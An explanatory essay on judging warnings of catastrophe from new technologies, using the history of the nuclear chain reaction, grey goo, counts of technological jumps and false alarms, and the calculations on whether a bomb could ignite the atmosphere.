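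As $k$, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the total number of fissions in a chain rises from 10 to 100. A physicist who counts neutrons can therefore tell that a lump is approaching the threshold of $k = 1$ while it is still harmless.

### Testing the parts

Once they knew about fission, physicists could break the question into smaller ones and answer most of them safely. The first was whether fission releases neutrons. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium and put it inside a block of beryllium. Radiation from the radium knocked slow neutrons out of the beryllium, and these split uranium nearby. Neutrons from fission would be fast, so a detector that responded only to fast neutrons could distinguish them from the slow ones. On 3 March 1939, at Columbia University in New York, Szilard and Walter Zinn detected fast neutrons from fission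 after one afternoon's work. Fermi's group found them with a different apparatus, and so did Frédéric Joliot's in Paris. The modern figure is about 2.4 neutrons per fission.

A chain reaction needs more than one neutron per fission, but that alone is not sufficient, because many neutrons are lost. Over 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which captures many neutrons without splitting. A reactor built from natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium-235 more easily, and the moderator absorbs some neutrons too.

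Fermi, Szilard and Herbert Anderson tried water as the moderator. They found that the uranium released more neutrons than it absorbed, and concluded that a mixture of uranium and water would sustain a chain reaction. The physicist George Placzek, who was visiting, corrected them by argument alone. He pointed out that the water absorbed too many neutrons, and that with less water the uranium would capture more of them without splitting. The three had measured correctly but had made a mistake in combining the result with the other losses. Häfele later saw the same weakness in tests of separate reactor parts.

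In early July 1939 Szilard calculated that graphite would do better. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, the experiment might have needed 50 tons of graphite and 5 tons of uranium and cost around $35,000, but nobody would pay for it. From the end of June 1939 until the spring of 1940, no one in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium. Then the government provided $6,000, and Fermi used some of it to buy graphite and measure how many neutrons it absorbed. The figure was low enough for graphite to work, and he reluctantly agreed not to publish it.

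Walther Bothe made a similar measurement in Germany in 1941 and got a value that was too high, probably because of impurities. The German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Evidence about a component can also lead people to wrongly dismiss a design that works, as it did here.

Fermi's team next built piles of graphite and uranium that were too small to sustain a reaction. They put a neutron source at the bottom and measured how quickly the neutrons thinned out towards the top. From that they could calculate $k_\infty$, the neutron multiplication factor for a pile of unlimited size. In 1941 it was 0.87. By July 1942, with purer materials, it was 1.007, so a large enough pile would sustain a reaction. The physicists had learned this from a pile that could not have run away. The small pile was an excellent substitute for a small-scale prototype, but only because they had a reliable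 theory of how neutrons escape.

The full pile, in Chicago, contained about 360 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium and uranium oxide. This was roughly seven times the graphite and ten times the uranium estimated in 1939, so the early reasoning was right that graphite would work but greatly underestimated the scale. As the builders added layers, they plotted the neutron counts and predicted which layer would make the pile critical. On 2 December 1942 Fermi had the last control rod withdrawn in stages. The neutron count rose and levelled off at each stage until the last, when it kept rising.

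With $k$ at about 1.0006, the reaction doubled roughly every two minutes. It would have doubled about every second if all the neutrons had come out immediately, but a little under 1% emerge seconds or a minute later. Physicists had discovered these delayed neutrons in 1939, so Fermi knew he would have time to react. He shut the pile down after a few minutes at about half a watt.

Yudkowsky's remark that the almost-working pile gave people very little warning is true of its power. But the value of $k$ gave more than a year's warning to the few people who knew it. (A bomb was still another matter. It needed nearly pure uranium-235 or plutonium, and fast neutrons rather than slow ones, so the pile was itself only component evidence for that.)

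### Fermi's "remote possibility"

Early in 1939, before anyone had detected neutrons from fission, Szilard wanted physicists in Britain, France and America to keep quiet about the possibility of a chain reaction so that Germany wouldn't learn of it. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia, to pass this on to Fermi, who had recently arrived there. Rabi reported that Fermi had answered "Nuts!"

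Szilard and Rabi went to ask Fermi why he had dismissed the idea of a chain reaction. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could then be made. Rabi asked what he meant by "remote", and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent isn't remote if it means we may die of it, and that he would be alarmed if a doctor gave him a ten per cent chance of dying of pneumonia.

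The story rests on what Szilard remembered about twenty years later, and retellings have made it more clear-cut. In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, Rabi asks Fermi whether chain reactions are real, and Fermi replies "Nuts!" In Szilard's account, Rabi had also passed on a request for secrecy, so Fermi may have been rejecting that as much as the physics.

Fermi had thought of a chain reaction independently, had already discussed it at a meeting in Washington, and was soon looking for the neutrons needed to sustain it. He and Szilard disagreed about what to do until there was evidence. Szilard wrote that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, as a careful scientist normally would, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the reaction would work and taking precautions.

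Szilard's proposal to withhold results made sense even if a chain reaction was unlikely. Unnecessary secrecy would only make a few physicists publish some papers late, whereas open publication could help Germany build a bomb first if a chain reaction proved possible. Even a ten per cent chance of a chain reaction was a good argument for a few months of silence. But the plan needed everyone's cooperation, and Joliot published. Fermi then saw no point in holding back, and by the end of April 1939 German physicists had alerted their own government.

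### Was ten per cent too low?

Yudkowsky, in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), argued that Fermi had no physical reason to put the chance of a chain reaction as low as ten per cent. He wrote that existing physics led one to expect a chain reaction, and that its impossibility would have implied some new fact. The lack of a demonstration by 1939 was weak evidence, because nobody would have managed one by then even if it was possible. He suspected that Fermi was playing the senior sceptic, and guessed that Fermi would have said one per cent, or one in ten thousand, if he had foreseen Rabi's answer.

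He therefore rejected the usual moral of the story, that people should multiply small probabilities by large stakes. Someone who can make up a small probability can always make up a smaller one. He wanted people to take the physics at face value, without first lowering the probability because the claim sounds absurd or most people who make such claims are wrong.

One of several objections from readers of the post was that ordinary matter is stable. The Earth hasn't exploded in a chain reaction, so if such reactions are possible, engineers must be able to create conditions for them that don't occur naturally, and the range of materials that fits this description looks narrow. Yudkowsky answered that anything unstable enough to explode by itself would have done so long ago, and that what remained should include materials just short of the threshold, which people could push over it. Another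 reader pointed out that the argument from stability would also rule out fire. Natural conditions don't always prevent nuclear chain reactions either, since uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon ran as natural reactors almost two billion years ago.

A more technical reply was that only three candidate materials, thorium-232, uranium-238 and uranium-235, survive on Earth in quantity, and of these only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction with slow neutrons. Its half-life is about 700 million years, some 4,400 times longer than that of the next longest-lived isotope that can do so. If uranium-235 had decayed as quickly as the other such isotopes, none would have been left. Yudkowsky partly conceded the point in a follow-up post, *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, allowing that Fermi's figure might have been justifiable.

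Whether Fermi's ten per cent was too low depends on what it referred to. It does look low if he meant only the chance that fission releases neutrons. Suppose a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, making 236 particles, and splits into barium and krypton. The heaviest stable forms of those elements contain 138 and 86 particles, or 224 in all, which leaves 12 surplus neutrons. Szilard reasoned similarly that the fragments must emit some neutrons. But a nucleus can also get rid of surplus neutrons by turning them into protons, and nobody in January 1939 could have calculated how many would come out free.

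If Fermi meant a working chain reaction, ten per cent is much easier to defend. $k$ is proportional to the average number of neutrons freed per fission, so a value of 2.2 instead of 2.4 would have lowered $k$ by about 8%, more than the margin of even the best piles of graphite and natural uranium. Yudkowsky's claim that impossibility would have required a new physical fact is true but shows little, because a slightly different value of a number not yet measured would have been enough.

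Readers also warned against judging Fermi's estimate by the outcome. His scepticism had presumably served him well on many ideas that came to nothing, and a single case can't show whether things he gave a ten per cent chance happened more than a tenth of the time.

### Which dismissals support the reductio

Fermi's estimate doesn't support the argument against the prototype filter, because he didn't dismiss the possibility of a chain reaction. He considered a 10% chance enough to justify experiments, and an estimate of 50% would hardly have changed that decision. Even at 1%, a $2,000 experiment is worth doing if a positive result is worth more than $200,000. The exact figure matters more for burdensome precautions, but 10% was enough to justify a short period of secrecy.

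Rutherford did dismiss the prospect, at least in public, and he was wrong within ten years. He had a good physical argument against one method and extended it to methods he hadn't examined, whereas the filter relies on the record of past inventions. His speech therefore supports a broader caution that an armchair dismissal applies only to the cases covered by the calculation behind it.

The best example of dismissing a new weapon on general grounds comes from a meeting in Washington on 21 October 1939, where Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller discussed uranium with a government committee. Colonel Adamson of Army Ordnance told them it was naive to think they could contribute much to defence with a new explosive. He said that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. Wigner replied that if weapons mattered so little, perhaps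 the Army's budget should be cut. Adamson then told them they could have the $2,000 they wanted.

His rule was a fair summary of how weapons had usually developed, but it was wrong about the bomb, which was ready less than six years later, in the same war. This is a clear case of the false dismissals we would expect from the reductio. It did limited damage because the physicists were asking for only a few tons of graphite and some radium, and each harmless measurement could change the probability substantially.

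## Grey goo and the record of false alarms

Colonel Adamson's rule failed on the atomic bomb, but a similar rule would have been right about many other frightening inventions, because they never arrived. Grey goo, probably the best-known example, is a hypothetical mass of microscopic machines that turn living matter into copies of themselves until nothing is left alive. People have worried about it since 1986, but nobody has built a machine that could do it, so those who used the prototype filter to ignore the subject have so far lost nothing by doing so.

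### Could the machines exist?

In *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described assemblers, tiny machines that would build almost anything, including more assemblers, by putting molecules together in a chosen order. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) quotes his central warning that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Drexler thought a simple laboratory accident could start this.

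A single working replicator outdoors would be the full hazard, as with a gene drive. Engineers could test a version that runs only on some artificial fuel, but they wouldn't learn from that how well a different version would do on leaves.

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001) that nobody needed to worry, because such robots would never exist. His reasons appear in excerpts that Finney (2001) posted to a mailing list. A chemical bond depends on the positions of all the atoms nearby, so a robot inserting one atom would have to control the neighbouring atoms too, with a separate finger for each. The fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit in the space available, which is about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across. They would also be too sticky, because the atom would often bond to the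 finger and stay there.

If Smalley's argument had worked, it would have ruled out grey goo completely, and nobody would have needed to ask how fast it could spread. He and Drexler argued about it in an exchange of letters, which Baum (2003) introduces in *Nanotechnology*. Drexler replied that his assemblers had no such fingers, and that he had always proposed moving reactive molecules into position, not individual atoms. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to each other, so they need no extra fingers to hold them. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines inside living cells, do precise chemistry without fingers. The online essay *grey goo is unlikely* repeats a common complaint that Smalley invented an unworkable design and then refuted it.

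Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he argued that it would need water. Machines that work only in water can't make steel or silicon crystals, and would share many of the weaknesses of ordinary life. Drexler answered that conveyors and positioning devices could bring molecules together without liquid, and that holding them in the right place would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley still thought that pushing molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that very few reactions would work reliably.

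The claim that controlled synthesis requires water is the weaker part of Smalley's case. In the 1980s Alexander Klibanov and his colleagues showed that some enzymes work in organic solvents with almost no water. According to Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote in 2004 that he knew of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions, but of none willing to endorse the claim about water. The length of the list is a better objection, and experiments can test it one reaction at a time. In 1999 Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee used the tip of a microscope to bond a single carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom. This is component evidence that positioning can work, but a machine that copies itself would need far more than one reaction.

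Smalley also took Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a tacit admission that the idea couldn't work. This is a poor inference, since the same reasoning would have ruled out the chain reaction because Szilard had not found a suitable element by 1938. Like Rutherford in his speech, Smalley had a good argument against one method and applied it to others that it didn't cover.

### How fast could they spread?

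Freitas left aside whether anyone could build the machines and asked what would limit them if they existed. Rocks contain too little usable energy, so the machines would have to feed on the biosphere, which supplies both carbon and fuel. He estimated that the simplest plausible machine would contain about 70 million atoms and could build its own mass in about 100 seconds. If $\tau$ is that building time and growth is exponential, the time needed to grow from a starting mass $M_0$ to a final mass $M$ is

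$$t = \tau \ln\frac{M}{M_0} = 100 \times \ln\frac{1.2 \times 10^{15}}{1.7 \times 10^{-18}} \approx 7{,}600 \text{ seconds}.$$

A single self-replicating machine and its copies could in theory convert all the carbon in the biosphere in a little over two hours. This calculation leaves out every practical obstacle, which is why exponential growth alone is a bad guide to the danger.

Machines drifting at a typical wind speed of 10 metres a second would need nearly a month to reach the far side of the world from one release site. Someone who released them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites could cut this to about six hours. Freitas therefore didn't think that travel time gave much protection, and he was right about a deliberate attack. But Drexler had warned about an accident, which would normally start in one place, so travel time would give useful protection.

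Scarce elements would also slow the machines. In the designs Freitas looked at, a shortage of sulphur might make copying up to 41 times slower, although a better design might need less sulphur.

The most important limit is heat. Building a kilogram of machine would probably release about 100 million joules (100 MJ), so converting the biosphere quickly would heat the whole planet. The Earth can radiate only so much heat at a given temperature, and it already has to get rid of what it absorbs from the Sun. If the last doubling of the machines releases $E$ joules, and the surface is to get no hotter than $T$ (in kelvins), that doubling must take at least

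$$t = \frac{E}{(2.8 \times 10^{7})\,T^4 - 1.75 \times 10^{17}} \text{ seconds}.$$

The first term in the denominator is the heat the Earth radiates each second, and the second is the heat from sunlight. If $E$ is about $5 \times 10^{23}$ joules and the allowed warming is 4 °C, the formula gives about 20 months. Machines that worked faster would produce more heat and be easier to detect. The table converts some of Freitas's results into everyday units, with a second column for machines that waste a thousandth as much energy.

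| Average surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 MJ per kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12 °C (about 4 °C of warming) | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100 °C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

The machines would give off heat, so to keep the surface at 27 °C they would have to slow down after converting only about 0.001% of the biosphere. The remaining 17 doublings would then take around seven months. Freitas concluded that careful monitoring would reveal an outbreak in time to act.

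The relation between speed and heat follows from well-established physics, but choosing between the two columns requires a guess about engineering. Drexler thought 0.1 MJ might be possible in theory. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it, and pointed out that living things use about 38 MJ to fix a kilogram of carbon. Freitas's own figure is a reasonable guess, but if it is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the reassuring 20 months becomes less than a day.

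Detection is useful only if someone can then stop the machines. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Ralph Merkle reported that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take a lot of effort to develop and deploy. Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems, worried in *Wired* in 2000 that a defensive shield of nanomachines might itself attack the biosphere.

### What became of the fear

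*Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), a report by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, examined the risks of nanotechnology. The two academies found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that self-copying nanomachines were possible, and no interest in building them among mainstream scientists or companies. They saw a more immediate need for research on nanoparticles, whose effects on health and the environment were uncertain. Their finding about self-copying machines was a good reason not to spend much money on grey goo in 2004. It was weaker evidence about what engineers might eventually build, since we would expect to find no papers on something almost nobody was working on.

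By then Drexler had changed his emphasis. In the letters Baum published, he described desktop factories with "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". He and Chris Phoenix argued in a 2004 paper that manufacturers don't need machines that can run and copy themselves outdoors, so anyone who wanted one would have to design it on purpose. They worried more about people using molecular manufacturing to make weapons. Drexler told Nature that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

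A factory bolted to a bench, fed with purified chemicals and controlled by a computer, can't start consuming grass because of a small fault. This is a good reason to dismiss the accident that Drexler originally described, at least for factories of this kind, but it doesn't rule out a weapon built deliberately.

Drexler had also asked for an independent scientific review, and a committee of the US National Research Council published one in 2006. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing would be, and it called for experiments. Progress since then seems to have been slow. A participant in the online discussion *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, who had followed Freitas and Merkle's attempts to build diamond-like structures this way, wrote that the project struggled for a long time. The same person mentioned an objection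 from *Soft Machines*, that molecules at this scale jostle so much that self-assembly makes more sense than rigid machinery. This objection is about engineering and is far from proving that the machines are impossible.

Whether grey goo is possible is still undecided, although there is little sign that anyone is close to building it. The filter was a good practical guide here. But its prediction that the first versions of a technology will be weak hasn't been tested on grey goo, because nobody has produced a first version.

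### Counting sudden jumps

A better test of the filter would use many technologies, chosen without regard to how they turned out. Nuño Sempere, the reader who contributed a tally to the 2021 debate, attempted this in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors probably weren't thinking about sudden jumps, and judged each mostly from its Wikipedia article. He decided that 19 had made a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He classed 12 of the jumps as big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies.

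Even if every judgement was correct, a sample of 50 leaves a 95% range of roughly 14% to 37%. Sempere also suspected that his interest in sudden jumps made him see too many of them. He gave a lower figure of 4 in 50, or 8%, by assuming that a closer look would confirm only a third of the big jumps.

Shah thought 24% was a reasonable estimate of the chance that a field makes a big jump at some point in its history, but he had several reasons for going much lower in a specific case. A warning usually concerns a particular moment, such as the first time a machine can do some important task. If a jump were equally likely to fall in any of ten periods, a 24% chance overall would leave 2.4% for each. Heavy investment should lower the figure further, because people will already have found the easy improvements. Shah also thought people could often have seen the cause of a jump in advance, as with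 nuclear weapons and spaceflight, though he admitted this might be hindsight.

He also disputed some of the individual cases. Few people were trying to increase petroleum use for its own sake, he argued, so even if petroleum use shot up, the relevant question is whether it suddenly became much easier to heat a home or travel a long way. Sempere had counted the MOSFET, a new type of transistor, but the first ones were slower and less reliable than existing transistors. Another reader added that the number of computations a dollar could buy had grown at almost the same rate before and after the MOSFET was invented.

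The research group AI Impacts measured jumps more carefully but chose its cases less neutrally. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Grace and her colleagues extended each earlier trend and looked for events that put progress more than a century ahead of it. They found ten clear examples, and 32% of the trends contained at least one. But they had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and had offered a bounty for suggestions, so Grace says that 32% could at best help set an upper bound on the share for technology in general.

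The result also depends on the curve used to extend a trend. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against steady or exponential growth, it was about 400 years early. But the largest British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and if that is the right comparison, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early.

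Trends in product features, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting small and doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for other trends. This fits Christiano's view that progress is steadier in the things people care about most, although Grace left open whether effort explains the difference.

Explosives show how much the choice of measure matters. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, reports that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT by weight. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* equates this jump to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But an atomic bomb cost roughly $17,000 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 including development, while TNT cost about $10,000 a ton (all in 2014 dollars). The comparison favours TNT, because its price excludes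 the rest of the bomb. Even so, a prediction that the cost of an explosion would fall gradually was not clearly wrong in 1945.

These counts are evidence against a rule that technology always improves gradually. We can't use them to estimate how often a warning of catastrophe is correct, because the ten jumps from AI Impacts include an Egyptian pyramid and a long bridge in New York.

### Counting false alarms

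Steffen Foss Hansen, Joel Tickner and a colleague came closer to that question in a 2007 review of environmental and health regulation. Critics often say that precaution leads governments to regulate risks that don't exist. The reviewers found 88 alleged false alarms by searching the literature and interviewing experts, and judged that only four were genuine false alarms.

Some of the other alleged false alarms had turned out to be real risks. In others, the science was still unsettled or the government had never regulated the supposed danger. The reviewers also set aside cases where critics had defined the risk too narrowly, or were really objecting that avoiding one risk had created another.

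The four genuine cases were alarms over a corn blight in the United States, the 1976 swine flu, saccharin and the safety of eating irradiated food. The swine flu alarm did the clearest harm. The US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and some of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder. Saccharin caused bladder tumours in rats, but through a process that doesn't occur in people. Hansen and Tickner returned to the four cases in a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency and found few parallels that would help anyone recognize the next false alarm.

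The reviewers upheld four of the critics' 88 accusations of false alarm, or less than 5%, but this doesn't measure the share of all warnings that are false. The result weakens the critics' case, since they had every reason to choose good examples. But the reviewers counted a case only if a government had acted and later evidence had shown the suspected hazard to be harmless, so they left out warnings that everyone ignored and risks that are still in dispute. Grey goo would not have qualified, since no government restricted assemblers. The reviewers were also defending precaution against its critics, and many of the classifications required judgement.

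Even a perfect count of false alarms would be better evidence about chemicals and diseases than about self-copying machines. Regulators usually have animal tests or sick people to study, and a mistake about a sweetener can probably be reversed.

### Separating possible dangers from imaginable ones

Removing the filter seems to let in every danger anyone can imagine, from Karnofsky's world-changing start-ups to the idea that dropping a pencil could end the world. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson addressed this problem in *Great Uncertainty about Small Things*, a 2004 article on nanotechnology. Arguments from mere possibility move from "this might happen" to a conclusion about what to do. Anyone can invent such an argument for or against anything, so Hansson proposed tests for deciding which ones deserve attention.

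Two of the tests are for symmetry. In the first, we check whether the same action could just as plausibly have the opposite effect. In the second, we check whether the harm is just as plausible if nobody takes the action. If either is true, the mere possibility of harm gives us no reason to choose one course over another.

One of the tests for the claim that research on assemblers might lead to grey goo is whether the research could just as plausibly prevent it. Freitas and Merkle argued in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that blocking the research would make the world more dangerous, because responsible groups would fall behind in developing defences. This is a serious reply if someone else will build the machines anyway. If nobody else is close to building them, the research creates the danger it would later protect against, and the two effects don't cancel out.

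The claim also passes this test, because a microbe that eats the whole biosphere is less likely to appear without the research. Evolution has produced new microbes for more than three billion years, and none of them has done this. That record doesn't cover a machine made from materials that life doesn't use.

By contrast, suppose someone says that a new kind of tin opener might destroy the world in some unknown way. It might equally save the world in some unknown way, and the speaker has given no reason to think either more likely. The claim therefore fails the first test, and we can tell this without examining any tin openers.

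For claims that survive, Hansson looks for features that make an unknown danger more serious: novelty, effects with no natural limit in space or time, and interference with complex systems that people understand poorly, such as ecosystems. Grey goo has all three. The tests show that it deserves a calculation like the one Freitas made, which took one researcher and no dangerous experiments, but they don't show that grey goo is likely or that anyone should ban the research.

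### Does a danger get 1% for free?

This leaves open what probability to assign to a claim that has passed the tests but has little evidence behind it. In December 2025 the philosopher David Thorstad objected to a common answer, which he calls the nontrivial probability gambit. He was criticizing people who think that protecting the very long-term future should be a leading priority. When critics challenge one of their assumptions, he says, they often reply, without offering new evidence, that it must have at least a modest probability, such as 1%, and that the stakes are high enough for 1% to be decisive.

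Thorstad objects that anyone can invent a catastrophe with enormous stakes. He imagines a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and says he would assign it a probability below $10^{-100}$. Also, no more than 100 mutually exclusive futures can each have a probability of 1%. He concludes that a strong and surprising claim should start with a tiny probability, and that its supporters must argue for raising it.

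Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticized, replied that Thorstad had misread him. He said he was arguing that when the stakes are very high, critics can dismiss a claim only by showing that its probability is negligible, not just that it is probably false, and that he was not trying to establish any particular probability. He also rejected Thorstad's view of who has to provide the arguments. Since people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, he argued, neither side can treat its own starting point as the default.

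Another participant thought the carols were a bad comparison, because that future is absurdly specific and nobody is trying to bring it about, whereas people do try to avoid disasters. A more sceptical participant showed how small probabilities can mislead. Gravity weakens with distance according to an exponent of −2. Suppose someone who doesn't know this gives the correct exponent 93% of the weight and, to be open-minded, gives −20 and −200 about 3% each. The average is about −9, which is badly wrong, and physicists already have the evidence to rule it out.

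Chappell is right about the logic, and it is the same point that Rabi made to Fermi about pneumonia. Thorstad is right that the logic can't supply the number. But his limit on mutually exclusive futures has less force against warnings about technology, because two different machines can both be dangerous. For grey goo, a better reason to start low is that several things all have to go wrong. Suppose, to use invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that free-living assemblers are possible, a 5% chance that someone would then release one, and a 10% chance that defences would fail. The overall probability is

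$$0.10 \times 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.0005,$$

or 1 in 2,000. That is 20 times lower than an automatic 1%, but still far too high to ignore with eight billion lives at stake. Each figure is also open to evidence. More experiments like the one by Ho and Lee would change the first, and a better estimate of wasted heat would change the third.

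## Igniting the atmosphere, and the bomb test that went wrong

Freitas estimated how fast grey goo could spread at most by comparing the heat its machines would produce with the heat the Earth can radiate, but he had to guess how much energy the machines would waste. Physicists in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, had used the same kind of energy balance to judge whether an atomic explosion could set the air on fire, which would be a much quicker catastrophe. No small explosion could have settled this, because air that doesn't catch fire at one temperature might still do so at a higher one.

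### What the physicists knew before the first test

In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, gathered a small group of theorists in Berkeley to assess the prospects for an atomic bomb. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) repeats the traditional account that the group settled that question quickly and spent the rest of the meeting on a hydrogen bomb. In the design they had in mind, a fission bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released far more energy. Edward Teller asked whether the same heat might also make the nitrogen in the air fuse.

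Hans Bethe, who had worked out the reactions that power the Sun, described what followed in a 1991 interview that the journalist John Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer thought igniting the atmosphere was a terrible possibility and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found this "just incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he got back. Later, at Los Alamos, Emil Konopinski did a more thorough calculation.

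It is hard to check how good these wartime calculations were. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report in 1943, but only references to it have been found. People now cite a later Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), which Konopinski and Teller wrote with Cloyd Marvin. It is dated August 1946, more than a year after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945.

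Teller told Fermi in October 1945 that he thought the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Bethe had no such doubts. He told Horgan that his only worry at Trinity was that the bomb might fizzle, because he had helped to design the part that started the chain reaction. Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the air would ignite. (James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, briefly thought it had when he saw the flash.)

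The Berkeley group badly underestimated how hard it would be to make a hydrogen bomb. Chadwick and colleagues quote its conclusion that one method could "be guaranteed to work", yet the bomb took another ten years. Bethe admitted that in 1942 the group had thought liquid deuterium might be very easy to ignite, but it turned out to be very difficult. For the atmosphere, this mistake was in the safe direction. If deuterium is hard to ignite on purpose, nitrogen should be much harder, since its nuclei have seven times the electric charge and repel each other far more strongly. Still, the mistake is a reason not to treat the group's confidence as evidence in itself.

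### The energy balance

A fire keeps going only if it gains energy at least as fast as it loses it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that hot air would radiate away. When they were unsure of a number, they chose a value that overstated the danger.

Two nitrogen nuclei release the most energy when they fuse into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. This reaction yields up to 17.7 MeV. The three physicists assumed that every fusion released the full amount and that all the energy stayed where it was released.

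They also needed the cross-section, which is the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. Nobody had measured it for two nitrogen nuclei, so they used 2 barns, or $2 \times 10^{-28}$ square metres, which is roughly the area within which the two nuclei touch. This assumed that every pair that touched would fuse. One version of the calculation ignored the electrical repulsion that keeps slow nuclei apart. Another included it, using George Gamow's formula for the chance that a nucleus tunnels through the barrier this repulsion creates.

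At a temperature of 10 MeV (physicists often quote very high temperatures as energies, and this one is about 116 billion degrees), nitrogen nuclei approach one another at about $1.9 \times 10^7$ metres a second. Air contains about $4 \times 10^{25}$ of them per cubic metre. The energy gained per nucleus each second is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(4\times10^{25})(2\times10^{-28})(1.9\times10^{7})(17.7\ \text{MeV}) \approx 1.3\times10^{6}\ \text{MeV},$$

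where the half avoids counting each pair twice.

The main loss comes from electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Cold air is transparent to these rays, so their energy escapes instead of heating the next layer. Konopinski and his colleagues called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor:

$$S = \frac{\text{energy radiated per second}}{\text{energy released by fusion per second}}.$$

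The fire dies out if $S$ is greater than 1. At low temperatures $S$ is enormous, because hardly any nuclei have enough energy to fuse. As the temperature rises, fusion speeds up faster than radiation does, so $S$ falls. Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* quotes the three physicists calling this "disquieting", because $S$ drops to only about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV. At that temperature most colliding nuclei have enough energy to overcome their repulsion, so more heat does little to increase the fusion rate.

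A safety factor of 1.6 is safer than it sounds, because the calculation already assumed that every pair of nuclei that touched would fuse. Nitrogen would have to fuse 60% more often than that to release as much energy as was lost.

This ratio left out a further energy loss. In a large volume of hot air, X-rays collide with hot electrons before they can escape and, on average, carry off some of the electrons' energy, a form of Compton scattering. The larger the burning region, the more energy it loses this way, so a fire that had started would tend to go out after spreading a small distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

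### The temperatures a bomb can reach

Reaching 10 MeV would itself be very hard. A small hot spot wouldn't be enough, because the fragments from each fusion would fly out of it before sharing their energy. Konopinski and his colleagues considered a sphere of air 57 metres in radius. Heating just its nuclei to 10 MeV takes about $10^{20}$ joules, which is more than a million times the energy of the Trinity bomb and nearly 500 times that of the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, the largest bomb ever exploded. They estimated that at most about 1% of a fission bomb's energy would be available to heat the air this way.

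Before LA-602 existed, Bethe (1946) published a simpler version of the argument in the March issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, when people were worried that a planned underwater test might ignite the sea. Some of a bomb's heat goes into its casing and other inert parts, so he estimated that the surrounding air or water would reach about a million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million degrees, and even there the fastest of the common reactions take millions of years to use up their fuel. Bethe calculated that even if a bomb heated water to the temperature of a star's centre, the energy from fusion would fall short of the losses by a factor of at least $10^{26}$.

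Readers had asked him why, in that case, the Sun burns. He answered that the Sun is so large that its radiation takes a very long time to get out, whereas a small pocket of hot water loses its heat almost immediately. Wiescher and Langanke note that the Trinity fireball was itself opaque for a moment and trapped its radiation, so its heat did not escape freely at first. This makes no practical difference at a million degrees, because a reaction that takes millions of years makes almost no progress in a few thousandths of a second.

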